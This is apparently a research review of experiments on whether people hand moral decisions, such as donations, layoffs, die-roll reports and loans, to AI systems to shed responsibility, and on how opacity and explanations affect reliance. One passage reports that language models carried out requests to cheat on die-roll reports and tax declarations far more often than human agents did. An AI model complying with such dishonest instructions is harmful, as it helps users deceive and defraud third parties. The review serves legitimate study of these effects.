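The second study, with 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, was meant to test the motive less directly. Some participants faced the same donation decision as the students, without the vouchers. The others only imagined making it, and no charity received anything. Hüholt and Szech reasoned that a real decision carries more responsibility, so people who want to shed responsibility should delegate more often when the donation is real, especially to an AI.

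Overall, 27.8 per cent of participants delegated when they could choose an AI, compared with 18.32 per cent when they could choose a person. This gap did not differ significantly between the two countries, or by age, gender or ethnicity, so it does not depend on the preferences of students at a technical university.

Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.92 to 29.74 per cent (p = 0.036) but lowered delegation to a person from 20.67 to 15.93 per cent (p = 0.003). With both delegates combined, real consequences made no difference. Hüholt and Szech had not expected people to delegate less to a human. They suggest that people may feel that if a human is going to make the decision, they should make it themselves.

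They summarise the contrast with an odds ratio of 0.60 and write that delegation to AI is 40 per cent less likely in the hypothetical case. That overstates the change. The odds of delegating are the share of people who delegate divided by the share who don't, and the 0.60 compares the change in those odds for the AI with the change for the human delegate.

| Delegate | Odds when real | Odds when hypothetical | Hypothetical divided by real |
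|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.74 / 70.26 = 0.423 | 25.92 / 74.08 = 0.350 | 0.83 |
| Person | 15.93 / 84.07 = 0.189 | 20.67 / 79.33 = 0.261 | 1.38 |

The odds of delegating to the AI are only about 17 per cent lower in the hypothetical case (an odds ratio of 0.83), while the odds of delegating to a person are about 38 per cent higher (1.38). Dividing 0.83 by 1.38 gives 0.60, and more than half of that contrast comes from the change in delegation to a person. Delegation to the AI differs by 3.8 percentage points and delegation to a person by 4.7.

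The study is therefore better evidence that real stakes make people less willing to hand a moral choice to a stranger than that they make people more willing to hand it to an AI. Delegation to the AI rose only slightly, and a wish to avoid responsibility doesn't by itself explain why delegating to a human became less attractive. Steffel and colleagues' work would suggest that people with more responsibility to avoid should also be more willing to pass it to another person.

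The real and hypothetical versions also differed in what participants had to do. When the donation was real, participants who kept the decision had a 20-second countdown in which to choose a charity or let the default stand. In the hypothetical version, participants only had to say whether they would decide or delegate, and knew they would never have to pick a charity. Delegating therefore spared participants effort and time pressure only in the real version. This could explain the small rise in delegation to the AI without any wish to shed responsibility. It can't explain the whole pattern, because delegating to a person spared participants just as much and became less common. The explanation would also require real stakes to have made people warier of strangers than of software, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

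### Ratings of the AI's ability

Hüholt and Szech's most direct evidence for flattering beliefs comes from three questions about AI that all participants answered after deciding. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that an AI could choose between the donations better than they could, that they had full confidence in its choice, and that AI can make good moral decisions. Among participants who could delegate to the AI, agreement averaged 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it averaged 2.47 in both cases.

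People's opinions of AI depended on whether a donation was real, so those opinions are not fixed. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the difference can't simply mean that people who admire AI delegate more. The difference is modest, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and even the higher average is below the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not come to think of the AI as a good moral judge.

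The published regression implies that people who delegated to the AI rated it at about 3.5 on average, while those who could have delegated to it but kept the decision rated it at about 2.4. The lower figure is nearly identical to the rating from people who declined a human delegate. The increase was therefore concentrated among people who had a decision to justify, as motivated belief predicts. But they gave their ratings after delegating, so they may have delegated for some other reason, such as convenience, and then decided that the AI must be good. In that case, the belief would have made them comfortable with delegating but would not have caused them to do it.

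The pattern could also result from an honest inference. Participants in the real version learned that university researchers were prepared to let this AI direct actual donations. They could reasonably conclude that the researchers considered it fit for the task, and so rate AI a little higher. Participants in the hypothetical version had less reason to conclude this, and those who could only delegate to a person had no reason to.

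The individual questions don't help much in deciding between these readings. A manager who wants an excuse has to believe that the system chooses better than she would. Yet across all groups, real consequences had their weakest effect on answers to the question about this comparison (p = 0.072) and their strongest on answers about whether AI can make good moral decisions in general. Participants also rated AI's capacity for feelings such as compassion and guilt slightly higher when they could delegate a real decision to it (1.83 rather than 1.70 out of 5), while their ratings of its ability to think and plan did not change. Hüholt and Szech see this as further support, because people usually say machines lack the feelings a moral judge needs. Almost everyone still rated AI's capacity for those feelings very low.

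### Felt responsibility

People who delegated the decision to another person reported less responsibility than people who decided for themselves, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.24 points wider when people delegated to an AI. Hüholt and Szech take this as a sign that delegating to AI is especially effective at relieving people of responsibility.

The group averages, calculated from their regression, make that less clear. People who delegated to the AI averaged 3.13, hardly lower than the 3.21 of those who delegated to a person. The difference was larger among people who kept the decision, who averaged 4.13 if they had turned down the AI and 3.97 if they had turned down a person. About two thirds of the extra gap therefore comes from people who did not delegate.

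One simple explanation is that some people who delegated to the AI would have kept the decision if the delegate had been human. If those people already tended to feel less responsible, their absence would have raised average felt responsibility among those who kept the decision. Averaging over everyone, whether or not they delegated, avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to be offered either the AI or a person. Weighting the figures by the delegation rates gives averages of about 3.85 for people offered the AI and 3.83 for people offered a person.

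If delegating itself caused the drop in felt responsibility, the average should have been about 0.07 lower in the group offered the AI, because more of them delegated, but it was no lower. The offer of an AI may have made some of those who refused it feel more responsible, which would have offset a real drop among the delegators. It is just as possible that people who felt little responsibility were the ones who delegated. Hüholt and Szech say they can't tell whether the delegating or the low sense of responsibility came first.

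### What participants knew about the AI

None of these comparisons varies opacity. Participants learned only that an AI would determine the donation, and those offered a human delegate learned just as little about that person. The AI may have been more popular because it was opaque or because of any other difference between an AI and a stranger.

In practice, though, participants knew less about the AI than about the other participant. They could guess fairly well how another participant would choose, since that person had read the same pages and faced the same choice. They had no reason to think that person was wiser than they were, which may be why only one student in 27 gave greater wisdom as a reason for delegating to a person. The AI could have been anything from a random number generator to an expert system with the full research on malaria and vitamin A. This uncertainty makes flattering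 beliefs easier to hold, as Hüholt and Szech argue, but it also makes honest mistakes more likely.

The AI was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the decisions of participants who chose for themselves, so it imitated the same kind of person as the human delegate. Had participants known this, they would have found it hard to defend the belief that the AI would decide better. Telling some of them would have come close to testing the claim directly. If the AI was popular because people were uncertain about its ability, its popularity should have fallen towards that of the human delegate among those who were told.

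Hüholt and Szech expect information to weaken algorithm aversion, so they regard the gap between delegation to the AI and delegation to the human as a lower bound. If they are right, the AI was popular in their experiments even though its opacity reduced delegation to it.

The dissertation that includes this research, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026), nevertheless concludes that AI can help people pass on moral decisions "particularly when system opacity enables self-justification". This is a reasonable hypothesis given the experiments, but they do not test it.

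The dissertation also covers two experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, in which people watched an AI make a decision and could then read an explanation of it. Most of them chose to read it. People who wanted to protect their existing attitudes asked for explanations less often, especially when the AI's decision went against their own judgment. This suggests that some people avoid explanations that might challenge their views. But the AI had already made the decision, so the experiments don't show whether the same people would have delegated more readily to a system that offered no explanation.

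### Sharing and delegating decisions about money

A transparent computer can also reduce people's sense of responsibility. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had 399 people at the University of Jena play a dictator game with the same payments as the wiggle-room experiments. Some dictators decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second person or a computer, and the selfish outcome happened only if both chose it. The computer picked each option as often as human dictators had in an earlier session, and the participants knew this.

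Dictators then rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision with a person rated it 14 points lower than those who decided alone. Those who shared it with the computer rated it another 2 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.48). Feelings of guilt did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Selfish choices were most common among dictators with a human partner and least common among those who decided alone, but these differences were not significant either.

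Dictators answered one question differently depending on whether their partner was a human or a computer. Each pair of deciders shared the better payment, and when a computer made the second choice, another participant who had no say received that payment. Dictators felt almost 19 points more responsible for this person's earnings than for those of a human partner who also chose. This makes sense because the passive participant depended entirely on the dictator and a computer.

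Kirchkamp and Strobel deliberately made the computer transparent and left the unpredictability of more complex systems to later research, so their experiment can't show whether opacity would reduce responsibility further. It does show that people can feel less responsible even when the machine is transparent. The experiment also differs from the manager's case because the dictators did not choose to involve the computer and kept their own vote.

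In another experiment, reported in Tontrup and Sprigman's 2025 preprint *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could choose to have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. Around 35 per cent did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer. Those who involved ChatGPT gave the recipient significantly less than those who did not.

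Tontrup and Sprigman found that participants with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT. This is good evidence against the possibility that the AI changed nothing because the people who involved it had already decided to be selfish. Without ChatGPT, the more generous participants would be expected to give more than the others, and they would be the most uncomfortable keeping most of the money. Using ChatGPT was also more common among people who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility for the payment. Involving ChatGPT took time, so a wish to save effort is an unlikely explanation, which makes this a clearer case of responsibility shedding than the donation experiments.

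It is unclear how much opacity contributed. Sending a payment code takes no moral skill, so participants gained little by overrating ChatGPT's judgment. Tontrup and Sprigman ran a control condition with an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, and they attribute the AI's appeal to people seeing it as an agent that can bear responsibility. On that account, ChatGPT would be more like the colleague in Steffel's research than like a coin. But ChatGPT is also more opaque than a simple program, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of opacity from that of perceived agency. If perceived agency matters more, explaining how ChatGPT works might not reduce its appeal, unless the explanation also made it seem less like an agent.

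In other experiments, people have not preferred AI to humans. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe one by Gogoll and Uhl that used a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who may send some back. Participants had to delegate a decision affecting a third party to either a person or an algorithm that played exactly as people had played before. Only 26.5 per cent chose the algorithm. This doesn't contradict Hüholt and Szech's results, because their participants never chose between the two delegates. People may prefer a human to a machine when they have to delegate, yet be more willing to give up their own decision to a machine than to a stranger.

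Feier, Gogoll and Uhl's *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports no significant difference in how often people delegated to humans and to machines. Their decisions seemed to depend on how much the person affected could expect to gain from the delegation. This is closer to honest trust than to shedding responsibility, and it counts against the idea that people stop caring about competence whenever they choose for somebody else.

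People also prefer machines for choices that are not moral ones. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), a counterpart in finance to *Trusting machines with morality*, used a trust game about lending. Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers were less likely to repay after a lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm, citing the lender's lack of effort and involvement. Lenders mainly had their own money at stake, so relief from moral responsibility is not the obvious reason for their preference. Part of the gap that Hüholt and Szech found may likewise reflect a general view that software is a more sensible delegate than a stranger.

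### Layoffs

Freisinger and Schneider's study is the closest to the manager's situation. According to stol.it's news report on the research, *Forscherin ortet noch viel Lernbedarf bei KI-Nutzung*, 58.5 per cent of participants who decided on their own behalf were willing to leave a difficult decision to AI, compared with 49.3 per cent of those who decided as someone else's representative. An earlier version of the study, *Only a Coward hides behind AI?*, found the same difference for layoffs.

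This seems to reverse the human baseline, in which people delegated more when they chose for others, but the comparison is not quite the same because a layoff hurts other people whether the person deciding runs the company or represents someone who does. *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), published by Schneider's university, FHV, attributes the representatives' restraint to their responsibility towards third parties. A representative has to answer to the person she represents, and saying that the AI chose whom to lay off may be a poor justification. Responsibility to others can therefore make people reluctant to give up a decision, even though it also makes the decision burdensome.

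About half the participants were willing to delegate the layoffs, compared with 17 to 30 per cent of those who could let Hüholt and Szech's AI make a decision about a real donation. This may be partly because the layoffs were fictional, so participants would never have to face the employees they let the AI dismiss.

Freisinger and Schneider also interviewed people about their reasons for delegating to AI. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, the main one was to ease the burden of responsibility. According to the news report, interviewees also considered AI fair, thought it better at analysing large amounts of data, and saw it as a relief for human managers. "Relief" could mean less work as well as less guilt. The interviewees were more open about wanting to escape responsibility than most of the students who delegated a donation to AI. This may be because the interviewees were discussing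 managers in general and had no decision of their own to defend.

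## Experiments that vary what users know about how the system behaves

The donation and layoff experiments didn't vary what participants knew about the AI. Other researchers have varied how much users can see of a system's behaviour or its reasons before they act. Most of these experiments involve cheating for small sums or dividing money, and in some, participants couldn't choose whether a machine took part.

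### Three ways to instruct a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a game that behavioural scientists often use to measure dishonesty. Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and, for each roll, earned the reported number in US cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

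In the first study, some of the 597 American participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program. One group wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as reporting a 6 when the die showed a 2. A second group trained the program by picking one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes too high, or always 6. The third group set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", without seeing what the program would do at each position.

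Köbis and colleagues reasoned that people want to avoid seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule that turns a 2 into a 6 has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program, which makes it somewhat easier not to see herself as a cheat. The researchers therefore expected less honesty with the training data and the dial than with written rules. They also ran a second study, with 801 people, in which those who had a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead.

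| How participants reported the rolls | Honest, in both studies | Chose the program when free to |
|---|---|---|
| In person | about 95% | not applicable |
| Through a program, with a written rule for each face | about 75% | 104 of 195 (53%) |
| Through a program, with a choice of training data | about 50% | 103 of 201 (51%) |
| Through a program, with a dial | about 15% | 99 of 200 (50%) |

The drop from 95 to 75 per cent surprised the researchers. Opacity can't explain why more people cheated this way than in person, because a participant who writes six rules knows exactly what the program will report. Leaving the reporting to a predictable machine apparently still made cheating easier.

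The 15 per cent figure for the dial somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Participants counted as honest only if they chose the accurate end of the dial, and the other six positions all counted as cheating. Someone who turned the dial at random would therefore have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, while someone who filled in the six rules at random would almost never have counted as honest. Köbis and colleagues also compared the average rolls that participants had the program report, a measure on which a small push towards profit counts as a small amount of cheating, and their main findings held.

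### Whether vaguer controls attracted more people

The last column of the table bears more directly on Hüholt and Szech's suggestion than the honesty figures do, though it has had less attention. Participants in the second study read about their interface and watched a short video of it before deciding whether to use it. About half delegated whichever interface they had, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so if they had the training data or the dial.

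Across the training-data and dial conditions, 50 per cent of participants delegated, about 3 points fewer than with written rules. Given the group sizes, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points fewer to 6 points more. The study could have missed a modest increase in delegation from vaguer controls, but probably not a large one. The dial also took less work than the rules, since participants chose one setting instead of six. Both the easier excuse and the saved effort should have made the dial more popular.

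Although the totals were similar, different kinds of people might have delegated. The dial might have attracted people who wanted to cheat and put off people who wanted to be accurate. If so, participants who chose the dial should have cheated more than those who had to use it, but they didn't. This check is weak for the dial because so few people were honest with it in either study. It is more informative for the training data, where about half the participants were honest whether or not they had a choice.

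So a vaguer interface changed what people asked for without noticeably changing how many of them delegated. Suppose the manager's layoff system had a dial running from "team strength" to "salary savings". By analogy, she might favour savings more with the dial than if she had to write a rule for dismissing the longest-serving staff, but she would be no more likely to use the system.

The analogy is limited because reporting die rolls tempts people to lie, but nobody agonises over it and there is little responsibility to escape. Köbis and colleagues call the task somewhat tedious and low-stakes. It also takes no skill, so participants had no reason to wonder whether the program was better at it than they were. The failed prediction therefore counts against the idea that people seek out a vague machine because it lets them profit without spelling out the lie. It doesn't settle whether people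 use an opaque machine to escape a painful choice, or to believe something flattering about the machine's judgment.

### Requests in plain language

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for another person and once for the language model GPT-4. They also reported some die rolls themselves. By the participants' own account, only 25 per cent of their instructions asked for any cheating, about the same as with written rules, even though GPT-4 is far more opaque than the small programs in the earlier studies and plain language leaves room for vague orders. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked the machine to cheat more than they asked the human (p = 0.12).

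GPT-4 received far fewer dishonest requests than a program with a dial, which suggests that the opacity of a system's inner workings is not enough to make people less honest. Participants had watched short videos of the machine carrying out honest and dishonest instructions, so they knew roughly what it would do with their words, although not how. They also had to write the instructions in their own words, which may have mattered more.

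People did treat machines and humans slightly differently in a fourth study, about taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then told an agent how much of it to declare, knowing that a 35 per cent tax would go to the Red Cross. They wanted human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and machine agents 82.9 per cent. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), and Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would add up to a lot of money across a whole tax system.

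The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions people gave them. When asked for maximum cheating, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied in about 60 per cent of cases in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task. Delegating to machines therefore results in more dishonesty, even if people request no more cheating from machines than from other people.

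In a supplementary study, participants could look at agents' past reports and choose which agent to use. They preferred dishonest agents, human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. People who wanted to cheat could use the reports to find an agent that would do it for them, so telling users how a system behaves restrains only those who want it to behave well.

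### Showing people what the dial does

People who used the dial may have cheated because they couldn't see what the program would do. But Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues point out in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* that the comparison doesn't establish this, because writing six rules, choosing among three sets of data and turning a dial are very different activities. They therefore gave everyone the same dial and varied only how much participants could see.

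Half of the 788 participants saw a preview table next to the dial. It listed ten example rolls, the reports the algorithm would make at the current setting, and the total of each. They could try as many settings as they liked before committing to one. The lowest setting reported the rolls accurately, for a total of 35, and the others raised the reported total in steps up to 60. The other half saw only the dial. Independently of this, the ends of the dial read "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" for half of the participants, and "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for the rest.

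| What varied | Average setting (1 = accurate, 7 = all sixes) |
|---|---|
| No preview table | 4.09 |
| Preview table | 4.28 |
| Labels "accuracy" and "profit" | 4.80 |
| Labels "honesty" and "cheating" | 3.56 |

Engelmann and colleagues had predicted that the preview would reduce cheating. Participants who saw it asked for slightly more cheating, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.294). Assuming groups of about equal size, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the preview's effect runs from 0.1 points less cheating to 0.5 points more, so a useful reduction is unlikely. The moral labels, by contrast, lowered average cheating by 1.24 points compared with the neutral labels. The most common choice was maximum cheating with the neutral labels and full honesty with the moral ones.

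Participants did use the preview. Those who had it tried an average of 7.5 settings before choosing, compared with 2.8 among those who didn't. They were also better at predicting what the algorithm would report at the setting they had chosen. Although they understood the consequences more clearly, they behaved no differently from participants without the preview.

People who chose high settings tended to underestimate how much they would earn, especially without the preview. This looks like a flattering belief about how little they were cheating, and Engelmann and colleagues raise the possibility that participants were justifying themselves. But at the highest setting the algorithm reported ten sixes, so any mistaken prediction had to be too low, which could explain part of the underestimation.

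Engelmann and colleagues' results weaken the claim that opacity caused the cheating in Köbis and colleagues' studies. The dial in those studies hid its effects, but people still cheated when Engelmann and colleagues gave them a preview of the effects. The innocent-sounding label "maximize profit" explains more of the cheating. Participants with neutral labels considered a high setting more permissible and felt more honest than those with moral labels, even though they had asked for more false reports. The preview changed neither judgment.

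Wording can't be the whole explanation either. Even with the word "cheating" on the dial, only 30 per cent of participants chose full honesty, and 20 per cent chose to maximise cheating. About 75 per cent of those who wrote explicit rules for Köbis and colleagues were honest. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that writing out each lie restrains people more than seeing the lies in a table does.

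How far the result applies to the manager depends on what kind of transparency she lacks. The preview showed what the algorithm would do but not why, and the algorithm was so simple that there was little to explain. Participants could also guess the essentials without the preview, because nobody could start without knowing that higher reports meant higher pay. The preview also didn't show anyone being harmed. The extra money came from the researchers, whom most participants probably didn't think of as victims. If the manager could preview the names of the three people her system would dismiss, she might well react more strongly than a participant who saw a row of sixes.

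Participants also had to delegate in this experiment. The algorithm reported everyone's rolls, and they decided only how it should report them. The results therefore cover only what people ask a machine to do, and a preview might still affect whether they want to use one.

### Avoiding an explanation that is on offer

A system can also remain opaque because its user declines to look. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had people act as loan officers for a private US lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. There were 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They considered pairs of unemployed applicants who needed money for living expenses, and saw details such as income, race, gender and family size. In each pair, an AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants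 could fund only the applicant the AI rated low-risk, or override the AI and fund both.

Some participants earned a fixed bonus, while others earned a bonus only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, lists the fixed bonus as $0.50 and the conditional one as $1. Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's prediction, and some could also choose whether to see the prediction itself. Chan's (2025) *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, the plan registered before the study, describes explanations that showed how much each detail about an applicant had contributed to the predicted risk. In some versions, these details included race and gender.

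Chan found that people whose bonus depended on repayment sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes a December 2025 version of the paper, reports that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the prediction and about 45 per cent chose to see the explanation. When Chan pointed out that participants could check the AI for bias, those whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those on a fixed bonus. Altiorem gives the difference as 8.8 points.

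The best reason to call this wilful ignorance is that it depended on what the explanation might contain. The difference between participants with money at stake and the others faded when the explanation was framed as purely financial, or when participants didn't know the applicants' race and gender. In one version, according to the registered plan, Chan replaced those details with whether an applicant's phone number was odd or even. Participants with money at stake were as willing as the others to read about phone numbers, so they weren't just avoiding extra reading.

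Looking at the explanations could also lead participants to give up profit. When explanations revealed that the AI had marked down applicants for being female or not white, participants were more likely to override it, even though following it maximised profit. Altiorem gives the increase as 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6 per cent, which implies a rise from about 18 to about 26 per cent. Most participants apparently still followed the AI after learning of the bias.

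Self-interest explains only part of the avoidance. On these figures, about half of the people on a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, though they gained nothing by it. Some may still have wanted to avoid an uncomfortable fact, but others may not have been curious or may not have seen how an explanation would be useful.

A second experiment supports that last possibility. Participants predicted whether a loan had been repaid and could pay for an explanation of the AI's "high risk" rating, which might have been due to a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, since they could discount the rating if it was based on the gap. Yet according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they were now willing to pay 25.6 per cent less for it.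 Their valuation rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the researcher explained this reasoning to them. A manager who never opens the explanation of her system's choices may likewise not realise that it would help her.

### Chosen and imposed opacity

Participants in Chan's experiment could see an explanation of the AI's rating if they wanted one, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a system that offers none. Those who skipped the explanation chose not to look, like the dictators who didn't click, but users of a system without explanations don't have that choice.

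Other people seem to notice this difference. Chan also asked participants how much of a second person's bonus they would take away, at almost no cost to themselves, for a selfish loan decision. The registered plan distinguishes between people who knew that the AI took account of race, people who didn't know, and people who chose not to find out. Altiorem reports that penalties were 51 per cent higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender influenced the rating. Users who ignore an available explanation can therefore be judged more harshly than users who had none.

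This doesn't mean people would prefer a system without explanations. About half of Chan's participants wanted to see an explanation and might avoid a system that had none, while those who would have skipped it might like such a system better. Whether removing explanations makes a system more popular depends on which group reacts more strongly, as did the effect of hiding the system's competence in the worked example.

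Removing explanations could also make people follow a system more often because they know less about its flaws, rather than because they feel less responsible. A loan officer who would have overridden the AI after reading about its bias no longer has a reason to. Chan's registered plan includes groups who always saw an explanation and groups who never did. If those who never saw one agreed with the AI more, the cause could be this missing information as easily as a better excuse. Either way, the difference would be in reliance, because the participants made the final decision about the loans.

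One person can also choose opacity and impose it on another. The manager's company may have bought a system without explanations because its directors preferred not to have a record of the reasons. She then can't find out the reasons, although the directors could have chosen a system that provided them. Experiments in which participants choose their own information don't capture this, nor do those in which the researcher simply withholds it.

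Most participants in Hüholt's experiments chose to read the AI's explanation, whereas fewer than half of Chan's did. The difference may be due to what people expected to find. Chan's participants sometimes had a hint that the explanation would involve race and gender, and some stood to lose money by acting on it. The share of people who avoid explanations therefore probably varies with what the explanations might reveal.

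### When other people don't know that an AI decided

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,905 people played five standard economic games in pairs, such as dividing money or deciding whether to trust each other. One player in each pair had ChatGPT's support, and in some versions could let it decide. The paper calls this delegation "transparent" if the other player could respond differently to ChatGPT's decisions and the person's, and "opaque" if the other player couldn't tell which of them had decided. This report uses "opaque" in a different sense.

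Players handed over 38 per cent of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other player could tell they had delegated and 41 per cent when the other player couldn't (p = 0.010). The preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), gives the second figure as 42 per cent. Those delegating knew the same amount about ChatGPT in both cases, so the study is evidence about disclosure to others, not about whether people prefer AI systems they can't see into.

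Players had a practical reason to keep the AI hidden. In the trust game, 74 per cent of people trusted a human partner with money, but 62 per cent did when ChatGPT decided for the partner. People also made less generous offers when they knew ChatGPT would respond. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that players anticipated these reactions and avoided delegating openly. Players also rated open delegation as slightly less appropriate than hidden delegation, so some may have worried about how delegating openly would look.

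If the manager hides from her staff that software chose the three names, she may avoid their anger at being judged by a machine, but she also can't blame the software in front of them. The small preference for hidden delegation therefore doesn't look like an attempt to shift responsibility publicly, although hidden delegation could still make people feel less responsible in private.

In another variation of the experiment, some players first answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, and knew that ChatGPT would take their answers into account when deciding for them. They delegated 39 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the other players. Having a little influence over the system's decisions therefore made no difference to how often people used it. Similarly, people in the die-roll game did not delegate more when the interface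 was vaguer.

### The transparency rule in the EU's AI Act

European law relies on transparency to make people use AI responsibly. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which Engelmann and colleagues quote, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as the manager's company. If her layoff system counts as high-risk, the provider will have to give the company enough information to understand the system's output.

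Such information can help a company that wants to find out whether its software is biased. Without it, nobody there could override a discriminatory recommendation as some of Chan's participants did. The experiments give less reason to expect it to restrain someone who would rather not know about the bias, or who knows and doesn't mind. In Harvard Business Review's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), Chan argues that companies can't leave the use of explanations entirely to individual choice when people have incentives not to use them. He recommends training and incentives that get managers to review explanations and record what they concluded from them.

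The same article mentions a 2023 reminder from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that lenders who use AI to refuse credit must give borrowers specific and accurate reasons, so someone has to look up those reasons. Similarly, if the manager had to give each dismissed employee the system's reasons in writing, she could hardly avoid reading them. By contrast, Article 13, as quoted, gives the company the means to understand the system but doesn't make her use them.

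The obligation is not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law of July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

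## Studies of whether people follow opaque systems more than clear ones

Studies that compare opaque systems with clear ones mostly measure reliance rather than delegation. Few researchers ask participants how responsible they feel, and participants usually answer questions that have right answers, such as how many handbags a shop will sell. Evidence that people follow opaque systems more closely would therefore make Hüholt and Szech's suggestion more plausible but wouldn't confirm it.

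*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) measured both reliance and delegation. Players of a lemonade-stand game chose how many cups to make and then saw an algorithm's recommendation, with or without an explanation. They could also press "Decide for me", which let the algorithm set the number without showing it to them. Most studies of opacity don't let participants delegate in this way.

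### Stock allocation at a fashion company

The clearest evidence that people follow opaque systems more than clear ones comes from a field experiment at a large fashion company, described in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022). *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article by Brown for the MIT Sloan School of Management, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, they received recommendations from a model they could easily understand, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model whose workings they could not understand.

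When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and did better at the task. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the clear one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees, ten of them decision makers, to find out why. When the clear model made a surprising recommendation, allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong. They invented explanations of how the sales figures had produced the recommendation, and then changed it. They couldn't do this with the opaque model because they couldn't see how it reached its recommendations. The researchers call this behavior "overconfident troubleshooting", because the allocators thought they understood the causes of demand better than they did.

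But the two models differed in more than clarity. The opaque one used 16 weeks of data instead of three, and accounted for promotions and holidays. An allocator who knew that a sale had just ended could see that the three-week average would be too high, so she had a seemingly sensible reason to object to the clear model. Her corrections may have done harm on average, but she might have made fewer of them if an equally clear model had included the promotions.

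Allocators also knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano et al. think this reassured the allocators, and attribute the higher acceptance to the colleagues' involvement combined with the allocators' inability to question the model. The experiment can't show what effect opacity would have had without that involvement.

Their involvement could also have protected an allocator from blame, because if a shop ran out of stock, she could say that her most respected colleagues had tested the tool. That would be responsibility shedding, but the interviews suggest that the colleagues' involvement reassured allocators about the model's quality, and the researchers did not vary how accountable allocators were.

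### One algorithm with several explanations

*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) avoided these problems by giving everyone who had AI support the same algorithm. Its 609 online participants ordered each day's loaves for an imaginary bread shop without knowing how many customers would come. In 30 of the rounds, those with AI support made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and chose one or the other. Demand was fairly steady for some participants and erratic for others.

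| What participants learned about the algorithm | Followed it, overall | With steady demand | With erratic demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| The reasoning behind its design | 46.5% | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| Its steps, as a decision tree | 37.9% | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Both the reasoning and the steps | 35.7% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Its running profit, next to their own | 48.2% | 41.2% | 54.8% |

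The published table gives 39.9 per cent overall for the decision tree, but this looks like a misprint. The figures for steady and erratic demand average 37.9, which also fits the reported p-value.

Compared with the group that had only general information, participants who saw the algorithm's steps followed it less (p = 0.074), and those who saw both the steps and the reasoning followed it less still (p = 0.015). Across the first four rows, people who saw the steps followed the algorithm about 37 per cent of the time, and those who didn't about 46 per cent. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 4 to 15 percentage points. So opacity can raise reliance even when the algorithm, its data and its origin stay the same.

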